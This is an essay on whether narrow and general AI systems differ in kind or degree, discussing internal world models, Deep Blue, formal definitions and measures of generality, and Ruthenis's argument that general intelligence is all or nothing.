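# Do narrow and general AI systems differ in kind or in degree? The case of internal world models

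## Narrow systems, general systems and models of the world

AI researchers call a system *narrow* if it is competent only in a limited domain, such as chess, and *general* if it is competent, or able to become competent, across many domains that have little in common. For most of the field's history, the systems that worked well were narrow. The large language models of the 2020s are far broader. They learn to predict text by training on huge amounts of it, and can then answer questions, write code and do office work. Researchers disagree about whether they differ from narrow systems in kind or in degree.

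On one view, narrow and general AI systems differ in kind because a general system contains a comprehensive simulation of the world, called a *world model*, and a narrow system does not. On a rival view, they differ in degree, because nearly every capable system holds some information about its surroundings, and systems vary in how much of the world this information covers, how accurate it is and how far ahead it reaches. The dispute depends on what "general", "world model" and "difference in kind" mean, and people use each of these terms in more than one way.

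### A chess computer and a language model

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, is the standard example of a narrow system. It chose its moves by search. From the current position, a move generator listed every legal move, then every reply to each move, then every reply to those replies. Each further half-move, or *ply*, multiplies the number of positions by about 38, so looking four plies ahead (two moves by each side) means examining about two million positions. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice, reduces the factor to about six and the four-ply total to roughly 1,300. An evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line. The program then played the move that guaranteed the best score even if the opponent always made the most damaging reply.

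Deep Blue's machinery was useless outside chess. In the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that Deep Blue could not steer a car to the store and buy milk (*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*). It could not even play checkers, a simpler game on the same board.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is an example from the general end of the range. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) presents it as a model for professional documents, coding, operating a computer, web design and cybersecurity. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes some of the test assignments. In one, the model has to use the expenditure reports of California's Medicaid programme to work out how much the programme spends on medical transport. In the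 legal assignments, it has to find the relevant facts across several documents and apply them in a finished piece of work. The scores are OpenAI's own and deserve some caution, but the variety of tasks is clear without them.

Language models also play chess. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 50 of them by their games against an opponent that moves at random, and tested a subset of the best against a chess engine with adjustable skill. The random opponent is very weak, and Deep Blue would have beaten it easily. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do competently, so a narrow system may still be stronger than a general one in its own domain. People, for example, are far more general than any chess program but lose to the best ones.

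There is no agreement on how wide the spread must be before a system counts as general. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence. He left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

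The words "or able to become competent" also matter, because Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality more by how much a system learns than by how much it already knows. Their intermediate case is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. A variant of its algorithm broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games, but it still could not do an everyday task such as fetching milk. The generality in this case lies in the training method, which can produce a Go player or a chess player, since a network trained only on Go plays only Go. A language model is broad in a more demanding sense, because a single trained network does all the tasks.

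### Three things that go by the name "world model"

The idea of an internal world model is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) compares the modern version to a computational snow globe, and adds that nobody agrees on what the model should contain or how accurate it has to be. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that the term is used for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Distinguishing between a state representation, a transition model and a simulator clears up much of the confusion.

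A *state representation* is an internal record of how things stand now. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its neural network takes in camera images of the living room, internally converts them into a position on a floor plan, and uses that position to compute commands to the motors. The floor plan keeps only the details of the room that the robot needs. By the paper's definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, from a class that the researchers fix beforehand, can recover the position on the floor plan from the network's internal activity. The function must be simple because a complex one might compute the position itself instead of reading it from the network.

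Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions. A robot can register that it stands beside the sofa and contain nothing about where it will be after its left wheel turns. For that it needs a *transition model*, which gives a probability for each possible next state, for every state and every action:

p(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the present state, a is the action, and s′ is a possible next state. Suppose the robot stands one metre from a wall, facing it, and the action is to drive forward half a metre. The transition model might assign a probability of 0.95 to ending up half a metre from the wall and 0.05 to getting stuck on the edge of a rug. The probabilities of all possible next states add up to one. In a world without chance, a single next state has probability one and the rest have zero.

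A system can use a transition model as a *simulator* by applying it repeatedly. It starts from the present state, picks an action, draws a next state from the model, and repeats the process for any number of steps. The resulting imaginary future is a *rollout*. The system can choose what to do without trying anything in reality by producing many rollouts with different first actions and comparing how they end. Zhu makes the usual distinction between *model-based* methods, which use an explicit predictive model in this way or to improve a policy, and *model-free* methods, which learn a rule from situation to action directly from experience and build no such model.

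A simulator needs a transition model, and a transition model needs some representation of states. But a system may track the current state accurately without being able to predict the next one, or may predict one step well without ever chaining its predictions together. So evidence that a network represents a chessboard does not show that it simulates chess games.

The survey *World Models* (2026) requires a world model to include both a compact representation of the environment and a prediction of how the environment will evolve. The most useful definition for comparing very different systems is also predictive: a world model is information inside a system from which one can predict the behaviour of its environment. A state representation alone is therefore only part of a world model. Under this definition, the designers need not have built a separate module for the world model, and the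 information can be in one place or spread through the network.

Li and colleagues point out that a program could perfectly predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves so far in a long table. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. If they are right, good prediction is not enough to show that a system has a model, and one has to look at how the system arrives at its answers. The opposite of a model in this debate is usually a *heuristic*, a rule that gives the right answer in a limited range of cases without modelling why. For example, "move a piece that is under attack" is a chess heuristic that often works, but it contains nothing about what the attacking piece will do if the player ignores the threat.

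### What it means for a model to be deep

People who hold that general systems have a "deeper" model of the world may be referring to the model's coverage, resolution or horizon. *Coverage* is how much of the world the model includes. *Resolution* is how finely it distinguishes states. For example, a weather model with a one-kilometre grid can place a storm over a valley, while one with a fifty-kilometre grid can only place it over a county. *Horizon* is how far ahead the model's predictions stay useful.

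A model's horizon depends heavily on small errors, because each step of a rollout starts from the result of the previous one. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it gets ten steps in a row right about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. A model that is almost perfect over one step may therefore be of little use for a long plan.

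The fourth property is *prediction under intervention*, which means predicting what will happen if somebody acts on the world, rather than what usually follows what. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, so a system that has observed many barometers can forecast storms from them. But if the system has learned only this correlation, it will also forecast a storm when somebody pushes the needle down by hand. Zhu makes a related distinction between passive models, which learn from observations such as videos, and action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an agent's actions. Even an action-conditioned model may predict the effects of some actions correctly but be wrong about others that its training did not include.

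A model can do well on one of these four properties and poorly on another. A table of planetary positions is reliable for centuries but covers only a handful of bodies, while a weather model covers the whole atmosphere but is reliable only for days. Neither is deeper overall, because that would require doing at least as well on all four properties and better on at least one. Many pairs of models fail this test, so those who think that generality grows by degrees need not think that all systems can be placed in a single ranking.

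The definition also does not require completeness. Zhu takes the word "world" to signal an ambition to be useful across many environments and tasks, and a world model need not capture every aspect of any of them. A *comprehensive* simulation is a much stronger requirement, and if it meant a simulation of everything, no person would have one either.

### Three senses of "difference in kind"

A difference in kind can mean that one system has a component the other lacks, as when one car has a reverse gear and another doesn't. For AI, this would mean that general systems contain a simulator and narrow systems do not.

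The claim may instead be that capability jumps when some smoothly increasing quantity, such as the size of a network or the amount of its training, passes a certain point. Similarly, water cools gradually but turns solid at a particular temperature. Systems on either side of the jump may have exactly the same parts.

*Universality* does not come in degrees. The best-known example is from the theory of computation, where a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. A machine that can run nearly every program, but not all of them, is not universal in this sense.

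Two systems can differ in one of these senses and agree in another. For example, one chess program might search through simulated positions, as Deep Blue did, while an equally strong one passes the position through a network that has learned to pick a good move at once. They differ in a component but not in capability, so no jump separates them, and neither is more general than the other. If two language models had the same design, but the larger could do long multiplication reliably, the smaller could not do it at all, and every size in between fell clearly into one group or the other, that would be a jump with no new component. Deep Blue also shows that universality may be a poor guide to breadth. Its chess program ran on a general-purpose computer that could have run any other program, within the limits of its memory and time, but the chess program was still narrow.

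Yudkowsky and Soares write that "generality isn't all-or-nothing. It admits of degrees." They consider an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, though they concede that there is no mature formal theory for measuring this. But the same page contains an example that many readers will take as a difference in kind.

### Alice, Beth and the closed street

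Two people, Alice and Beth, move to a new town. Alice memorises a separate list of turns for getting to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth memorises a map of the town. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that Alice may be faster on the routes she has learned, since Beth has to spend time planning, but Beth will do better everywhere else.

Suppose the town has 50 places worth driving to. Because of one-way streets, the way back may not be the way there reversed, so a complete set of routes contains 50 × 49 = 2,450. By comparison, the map might have 120 street segments, each with its length, its direction of traffic and the junctions at its two ends. The map is also a small transition model, in which the state is the junction where the driver is, the action is the street she takes, and the next state is the junction that street leads to. To plan a trip, Beth traces possible journeys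 outward from her starting point until one of them reaches the destination, and keeps the shortest.

Now suppose Alice has memorised all 2,450 shortest routes. The two women would take the same turns on every trip, so nobody watching them drive could tell which one had the map. As long as the town stayed the same, they would get equal marks on a driving test of any length.

When the council closes a street, Beth strikes out one of her 120 entries and plans as before, but Alice has to relearn every route that used that street. If her routes cross eight segments on average, they make 19,600 crossings in total, or about 163 per segment, and a busy central street will have many more. When a new shop opens, Alice needs 100 new routes, one to the shop from each of the 50 old places and one back, while Beth may need only one or two new segments. In a town ten times the size, with streets in the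 same proportion, Alice would need 249,500 routes and Beth 1,200 segments.

Real systems can fail in the same way as Alice. Quanta Magazine reports on a language model that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets. A test in familiar conditions cannot distinguish a world model from a large enough stock of answers, so testers have to change the conditions and see how much performance drops.

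Beth can also use her map for more than getting from one place to another. It can help her avoid rush-hour traffic or design the streets of another town. This reuse is the strongest reason for connecting world models with generality, because the same information supports many tasks without separate preparation for each.

The example is less clear evidence for a difference in kind than it seems, though. Beth has a mental map and Alice doesn't, but a third newcomer could have a partial one, covering the centre, and memorise his routes through the suburbs. His map could cover a tenth of the town or nine tenths, and the more it covered, the better he would cope with closed streets. Alice can also get around some closures. If her usual route to the office is blocked, she can drive to the grocery store by one memorised route and from there to the office by another, provided that neither uses the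 closed street. Once she starts splitting up her routes and joining the pieces in new ways, she is using her list as a rough map.

Even at her best, Beth is also limited to a map of one town. In the next town she is as lost as Alice until she learns a new map. What helps her there is her ability to learn maps, which is different from the map she already has.

### The trouble with Deep Blue

Like Beth, Deep Blue had a model of its world, though that world was very small. Its programmers gave it a complete state representation, which recorded the piece on each square, whose turn it was, and the facts about earlier play that the rules require, such as whether the king had moved. They also gave it a transition model. The rules of chess determine exactly one next position for any position and legal move, and the program computed that position without error. Its search was a simulation in the full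 sense of the word, and it stepped through enormous numbers of possible futures before every move.

This model surpasses any that people have of the physical world on three of the four measures of depth. Its resolution is perfect because chess contains no detail finer than a piece on a square. Its predictions under intervention are perfect because every move the program tries in its search is an intervention, and the computed result is the true one. Only computing time limits its horizon, since no error builds up along a line of play. The rules do not determine which move an opponent will choose, but Deep Blue did not need to predict it because it prepared for the worst reply available. The model falls short on coverage, since it represents only 64 squares and at most 32 pieces, and nothing of the table, the room or the person playing against it.

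Deep Blue had an exact simulation of its world but could only play chess, so having a simulation cannot by itself make a system general. Deep Blue did not learn its simulation, but counting only learned ones would not change the conclusion. Engineers have since built systems that learn their simulators, yet a program that worked out the rules of chess for itself, and nothing else, would be just as narrow as Deep Blue.

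The proposed difference in kind therefore has to rest on the word "comprehensive". That word describes coverage, which is a matter of degree. A model might cover one game, ten games, a town or most office work. Anyone arguing for a difference in kind must also show either that capability jumps once coverage passes some point, or that systems with the broadest coverage have an all-or-nothing property, like the universality of a computer.

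## Definitions and scales of generality

Researchers need a way to describe how general a system is before they can find a jump in generality or rule one out. Most proposals treat generality as a matter of degree, but a few sort systems into two groups. Hardly any of the proposals mention world models.

### Success in every computable environment

The best-known mathematical definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed some 70 earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

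Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

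The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for making the simpler guess.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that collects the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two scores 0.25. A generalist that collects 0.6 of the reward in each environment scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244. The specialist scores slightly higher although it can cope with only one environment, so a higher score does not necessarily mean greater breadth.

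A specialist in a complicated environment scores much lower. If its one environment had been the 5-bit one, it would have scored only 0.031. Deep Blue also scores low, because chess takes many bits to describe and the program earns little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple agent that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, this agent takes the action with the best reward record for its current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It ranks above Deep Blue because many environments have some regularity that it can exploit.

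This comparison bears on world models because Deep Blue has a perfect transition model but ranks below the simple agent, which has none. The simple agent records which actions were rewarded, but not which states they led to.

Looking ahead does help in Legg and Hutter's other examples. In one, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. It gets a small reward for resting and nothing for climbing, but sliding down afterwards brings a much larger reward. An agent that considers only the next reward rests forever, apart from the occasional random climb, while one that estimates the next two rewards climbs. AIXI, a theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. AIXI comes as close as anything could to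 having a comprehensive simulation. But the formula used to score agents "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", and an agent with no simulation would get the same score if it collected the same rewards.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this also makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, equal weights would be just as reasonable in the toy case, and the generalist would then score 0.6 to the specialist's 0.33. Complexity also depends on the programming language. Changing the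 language alters each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is trivial for a long program, but three extra bits cut a weight to an eighth of its value.

### Speed of learning

Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent a higher score for doing well, wherever its ability came from. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill alone because developers can "buy" it, by writing their own knowledge into a program or by training it on unlimited data. People have to learn chess, so a person's strong play is evidence of a broader ability to learn, whereas Deep Blue's is evidence only that its programmers had this ability.

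Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how well a system learns over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000. Though equally skilled, the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) takes the definition to imply that general intelligence is a scale rather than a binary property.

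Chollet also describes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possibility has none, because its programmer has provided for every situation it meets. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs has *local* generalisation. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have *broad* generalisation. *Extreme* generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet attributed it only to humans and possibly other animals. He calls the human form "generality", though he says it is general only in a limited sense. Universality would be a further step, which he does not consider a reasonable goal for AI.

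On this definition, a built-in world model counts against a system. Deep Blue's programmers supplied its simulation of chess, so the simulation explains the program's skill without requiring the program to be intelligent. A system that worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few matches would count as much more intelligent, even if its model of that game was less accurate than Deep Blue's model of chess. In the example of the two newcomers to a town, Chollet would measure Beth's ability to learn maps, not the map she already has. He also wouldn't require her to learn a map if she could master new towns just as quickly another way.

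Definitions based on efficient learning have difficulty with a system that has finished learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) measures efficiency by the useful structure a system gains for the physical work it expends, so a system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero. The paper does not conclude that the system's intelligence is also zero, and treats what it has already acquired as a separate quantity. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence.

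Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of abstract puzzles meant to be new to the test-taker. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. It finds the opposite fault in performance-based definitions, which can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

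### Two categories or five levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes a more practical approach and rates systems on performance and generality. Performance has several levels, defined by comparison with skilled adults, but generality has only two, narrow and general. Deep Blue has a high performance rating among narrow systems, and the original ChatGPT has a low one among general systems. The ratings depend on what systems can do, not how they do it, so the line between narrow and general is not a claim about world models.

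Classifying AI systems as either narrow or general is convenient, but it gives the same label to a program that plays one game and a program that plays fifty. It also forces a decision about every system in between. In 2025 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this two-way division and proposed five levels of generality instead. Five levels preserve more of the differences among systems, though somebody still has to decide where each level begins. A boundary that people draw for convenience is not evidence of a gap between the systems on either side, just as a voting age of 18 is not evidence that people change abruptly on that birthday.

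### Averages and weak points

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, calls an AI system generally intelligent if it can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. According to Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues follow the theory behind most modern IQ tests and divide this standard into ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Having a world model is not one of the ten. They score a system from 0 to 100% on each ability and take the ordinary average, which gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%. The definition therefore measures systems by degree but places those at the top of the scale in a separate category.

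Fourati objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, for example, and still got 58%. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores on the n abilities. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores count for more, and the formula becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Fourati's *coherence measure* is the formula's average value between p = −1 and p = 1.

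Take one system that scores 100, 100, 70 and 10 on four abilities, and another that scores 60 on all of them:

| | Uneven profile | Even profile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 51 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 30 | 60 |
| Coherence measure | 51 | 60 |

The uneven system scores higher on the ordinary average but lower on every other measure. Under the coherence measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%.

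The idea is reasonable, since skill at mathematics doesn't make up for being unable to remember anything from one day to the next. The exact percentages are less trustworthy. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero regardless of the other scores, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but a floor of one thousandth would give about 32%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because an easier or harder set of puzzles would have produced a different percentage.

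The measure can also make a small gain look like a jump. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from zero to 1%, its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 40%. Someone who saw only the geometric mean might think the model had acquired a new ability.

### Does one factor explain the scores?

Adding up abilities makes more sense if they are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in language models. His data cover 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores are missing.

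Krakauer used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among models. If it captured all the variation, one number per model would be enough to reproduce every score. It captured 90% among 19 models that had all taken the same five tests (general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science). The figure for people is usually 40–60%.

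The scores rise and fall together partly because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, the first component still captured 77% of the variation. He also reports an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call the factor achievement, because the tests seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

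Krakauer argues that the factor has weakened. On a set of four tests, the first component accounted for 79% of the variation among models released up to February 2023, 92% from then until March 2024, 80% over the following six months, and 64% after that, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. But the first figure is based on three models and the last on four, so one unusual release can change the result a great deal. Krakauer accepts that he cannot confirm a second factor statistically. When he adds the models one at a time to a single growing sample, the first component's share never falls below 90%.

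Krakauer also finds a division beneath the general factor. After he subtracts the factor, competition mathematics groups with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, while seven of the ten correlations between tests turn negative. The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the subtraction itself tends to produce them. The five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remainders must sum to roughly zero, and a model that is above expectation on one test must be below it on another. If the five remainders were equally variable, this constraint alone would make the average correlation −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The grouping of the tests may still be real.

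Even a strong and stable factor would not show that one mechanism produces the scores. Psychologists have argued for a century over whether *g* is a single capacity or a by-product of many overlapping ones. In language models, the factor could come from a common world model, but it could also come from largely shared training text, similar designs, or developers' work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. The factor also describes a population of systems, not the breadth of any one of them. Adding five specialists to Krakauer's sample, each perfect on one test and very poor on the rest, would have weakened the factor without changing how general the other models were.

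### The case against a single scale

Generality can be defined without assuming a hidden quantity called intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define it as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. Because two models with the same average may behave very differently, since one might fail only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones, they add a second measure. It is high if success is concentrated on easier tasks and falls off cleanly as tasks get harder.

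Taken alone, this second measure can rate a weaker model as more general than a stronger one. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 10. By the formula that Dhar and colleagues give, the first is about 32 times as general, although the second solves all the same tasks and many more. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing models of similar overall ability. Both measures also depend on the choice of tasks. If the distribution contains only chess problems, a chess program will appear highly general.

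Like Legg and Hutter, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) hold in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that an intelligence is more general the more kinds of goal it can achieve and the more kinds of environment it can cope with. But there are vastly many possible goals and environments, and they think any way of dividing these up and weighing them against each other will be arbitrary. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, just as plausible, would give a very different answer.

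Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI *strange intelligence* because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would share. An image classifier can be extremely reliable on ordinary photographs and still be fooled by a change too small for a person to see. They caution against treating such a mistake as proof that a system lacks general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions. They also give little weight to a high score on an IQ test. Such scores may go along with other abilities in people, but there is no reason to assume that they do in machines.

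Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general to some degree, with "no sharp break" between the two. Their argument is strong against a single ranking of all systems, but many pairs can still be compared. If one system does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher under any reasonable weighting of the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrow compared with people by almost any plausible standard. Comparison is difficult when two systems have different strengths, as a language model and a person do.

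*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are not general either. According to the paper, humans specialize in the tasks that mattered for survival and seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are missing. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who has no chance against an ordinary modern chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the human brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

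Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to abandon generality as a goal in favor of *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which could learn to surpass people at anything people do and also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns. This measure is close to Chollet's proposal, but as stated it does not correct for prior knowledge, so developers could improve a system's result by training it beforehand on similar tasks. They also do not specify what makes a task useful.

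Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is best for every problem. They add that a system with a fixed amount of energy must spread it more thinly as the number of tasks grows. This would be decisive if each task needed a separate share, but Beth's map serves thousands of journeys at once. They also accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. How much a general system loses to specialists therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common.

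They also give world models an unusually prominent place. They argue that a world model allows a system to simulate and plan, and so to handle a new task with few or no examples. Yet they regard it only as a promising means to fast learning, and state that their definition does not require any particular architecture.

### What performance leaves open

A definition based on performance cannot show how a system produces its answers. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up replies in a table that covers everything its partner could possibly say. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that the table would need 10^400 entries even for 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80.

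Broad competence is therefore some evidence about a system's internals, because it rules out a complete table of answers, but it leaves many other possibilities. Researchers on software agents have long distinguished *deliberative* designs, which reason with an internal representation of the environment, from *reactive* ones, which use rules to go straight from a situation to an action (Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*). A system might also combine the two, or have good models of some domains and a collection of heuristics for the rest. If all these systems did equally well on the same tasks, Legg and Hutter's formula, Hendrycks and colleagues' average and Fourati's coherence measure would give them equal scores.

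Chollet's definition draws finer distinctions because it depends on how a system acquired its skill. But two systems could learn equally fast and still work differently inside.

Systems can differ in kind even if their performance falls on a gradual scale. A ranking of cars by how many parking spaces they can get into might be quite smooth even if only some of the cars had a reverse gear. Most definitions make generality a matter of degree, but this does not refute the claim that general systems contain something narrow ones lack. To support that claim, its defenders would have to show that broad competence requires a world model, or find one by examining the systems' internals.

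## Arguments that generality is all or nothing, and the replies

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues step by step that general systems contain something narrow ones lack. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Ruthenis wanted to explain why some people who work on it, including Yudkowsky and Soares, are so much more pessimistic than others. He attributes his own pessimism to a single belief, that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, "with nothing in-between".

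### Ruthenis's argument

Ruthenis begins with the universality of computers, or *Turing-completeness*, which assumes unlimited memory and time. Systems that fall short of it, even slightly, can never do some tasks. For example, a device that can count only to ten can check whether the brackets in a formula match when they are nested ten deep, but not eleven. A Turing-complete system has no such limit, so at least one important capability is all or nothing.

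Ruthenis then turns to probability theory. A few modest requirements on consistent degrees of belief determine the rules of probability, so anything that reasons correctly under uncertainty must follow those rules in some form. He takes this as a sign that the structure of reality can leave only one way of doing something.

Ruthenis argues that people are universal in the way computers are. They can model any mathematical object and compress a complicated system into a simpler one with its own rules, for example by treating thousands of traders as a market or a long series of chess moves as a strategy. If mathematics can describe everything in the universe, people can understand everything in it. Some systems are too big to hold in one's head, but he regards this as a quantitative limit, which pen and paper can ease.

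He also thinks that a capable agent needs this ability. An agent is part of its world, so its model must be smaller than the world and leave out most of the detail. It uses abstractions such as "market" instead. But it cannot know in advance which abstractions it will need, because biology, particle physics and geopolitics have very little in common. Ruthenis concludes that the agent must be able to model anything.

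The agent must also be able to use its models. In this account, general intelligence is a planning algorithm that takes any model, including one the agent has just built, and works out how to reach any goal. Without it, a system that acquires a new concept needs practice or further training before it can act on that concept. Ruthenis gives the example of a person who has forgotten how to play tic-tac-toe. Somebody tells her the rules and gives her an hour to think before she plays a machine that moves at random. She will win easily, without having to discover good moves by playing hundreds of imaginary games. She can see from the rules that the centre is a good square, since it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of an edge on two.

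Ruthenis allows that a general system might know very little and lack a comprehensive simulation of the world, as long as it could extend its world model in any direction and plan with whatever it added. Deep Blue is therefore no counterexample, because it had a perfect model of chess but could not add anything to it. Like Chollet, Ruthenis cares more about a system's ability to learn than about what it already knows, but he also requires that the system be able to plan with a new model immediately.

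### How much follows from Turing-completeness

A reader called cfoster0 challenged the argument on LessWrong, the online forum where Ruthenis published it, by pointing out that Turing-completeness is extremely easy to achieve. One of his examples was Rule 110, which operates on a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. With the right starting row, this rule can carry out any computation. Ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades without becoming generally intelligent.

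After a system passes the threshold, it can improve only by gaining more memory and better programs, and both come in degrees. No real computer or brain is strictly Turing-complete, because its memory is finite. A device that can count only to ten and one that can count only to a million will each fail on some formula, but nobody is ever likely to write a formula on which the second would fail. The strict definition puts both devices in the same category, although the second is far more useful.

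Ruthenis agrees that Turing-completeness is not enough for general intelligence and that a system also needs the planning algorithm. He says of general intelligence that "its binariness is inherited from the binariness of Turing-completeness." This doesn't follow, because something can require an all-or-nothing ingredient and still come in degrees. A car needs an engine to move under its own power, for example, but cars with engines vary greatly in speed. Ruthenis has to show that the planning algorithm is itself all or nothing.

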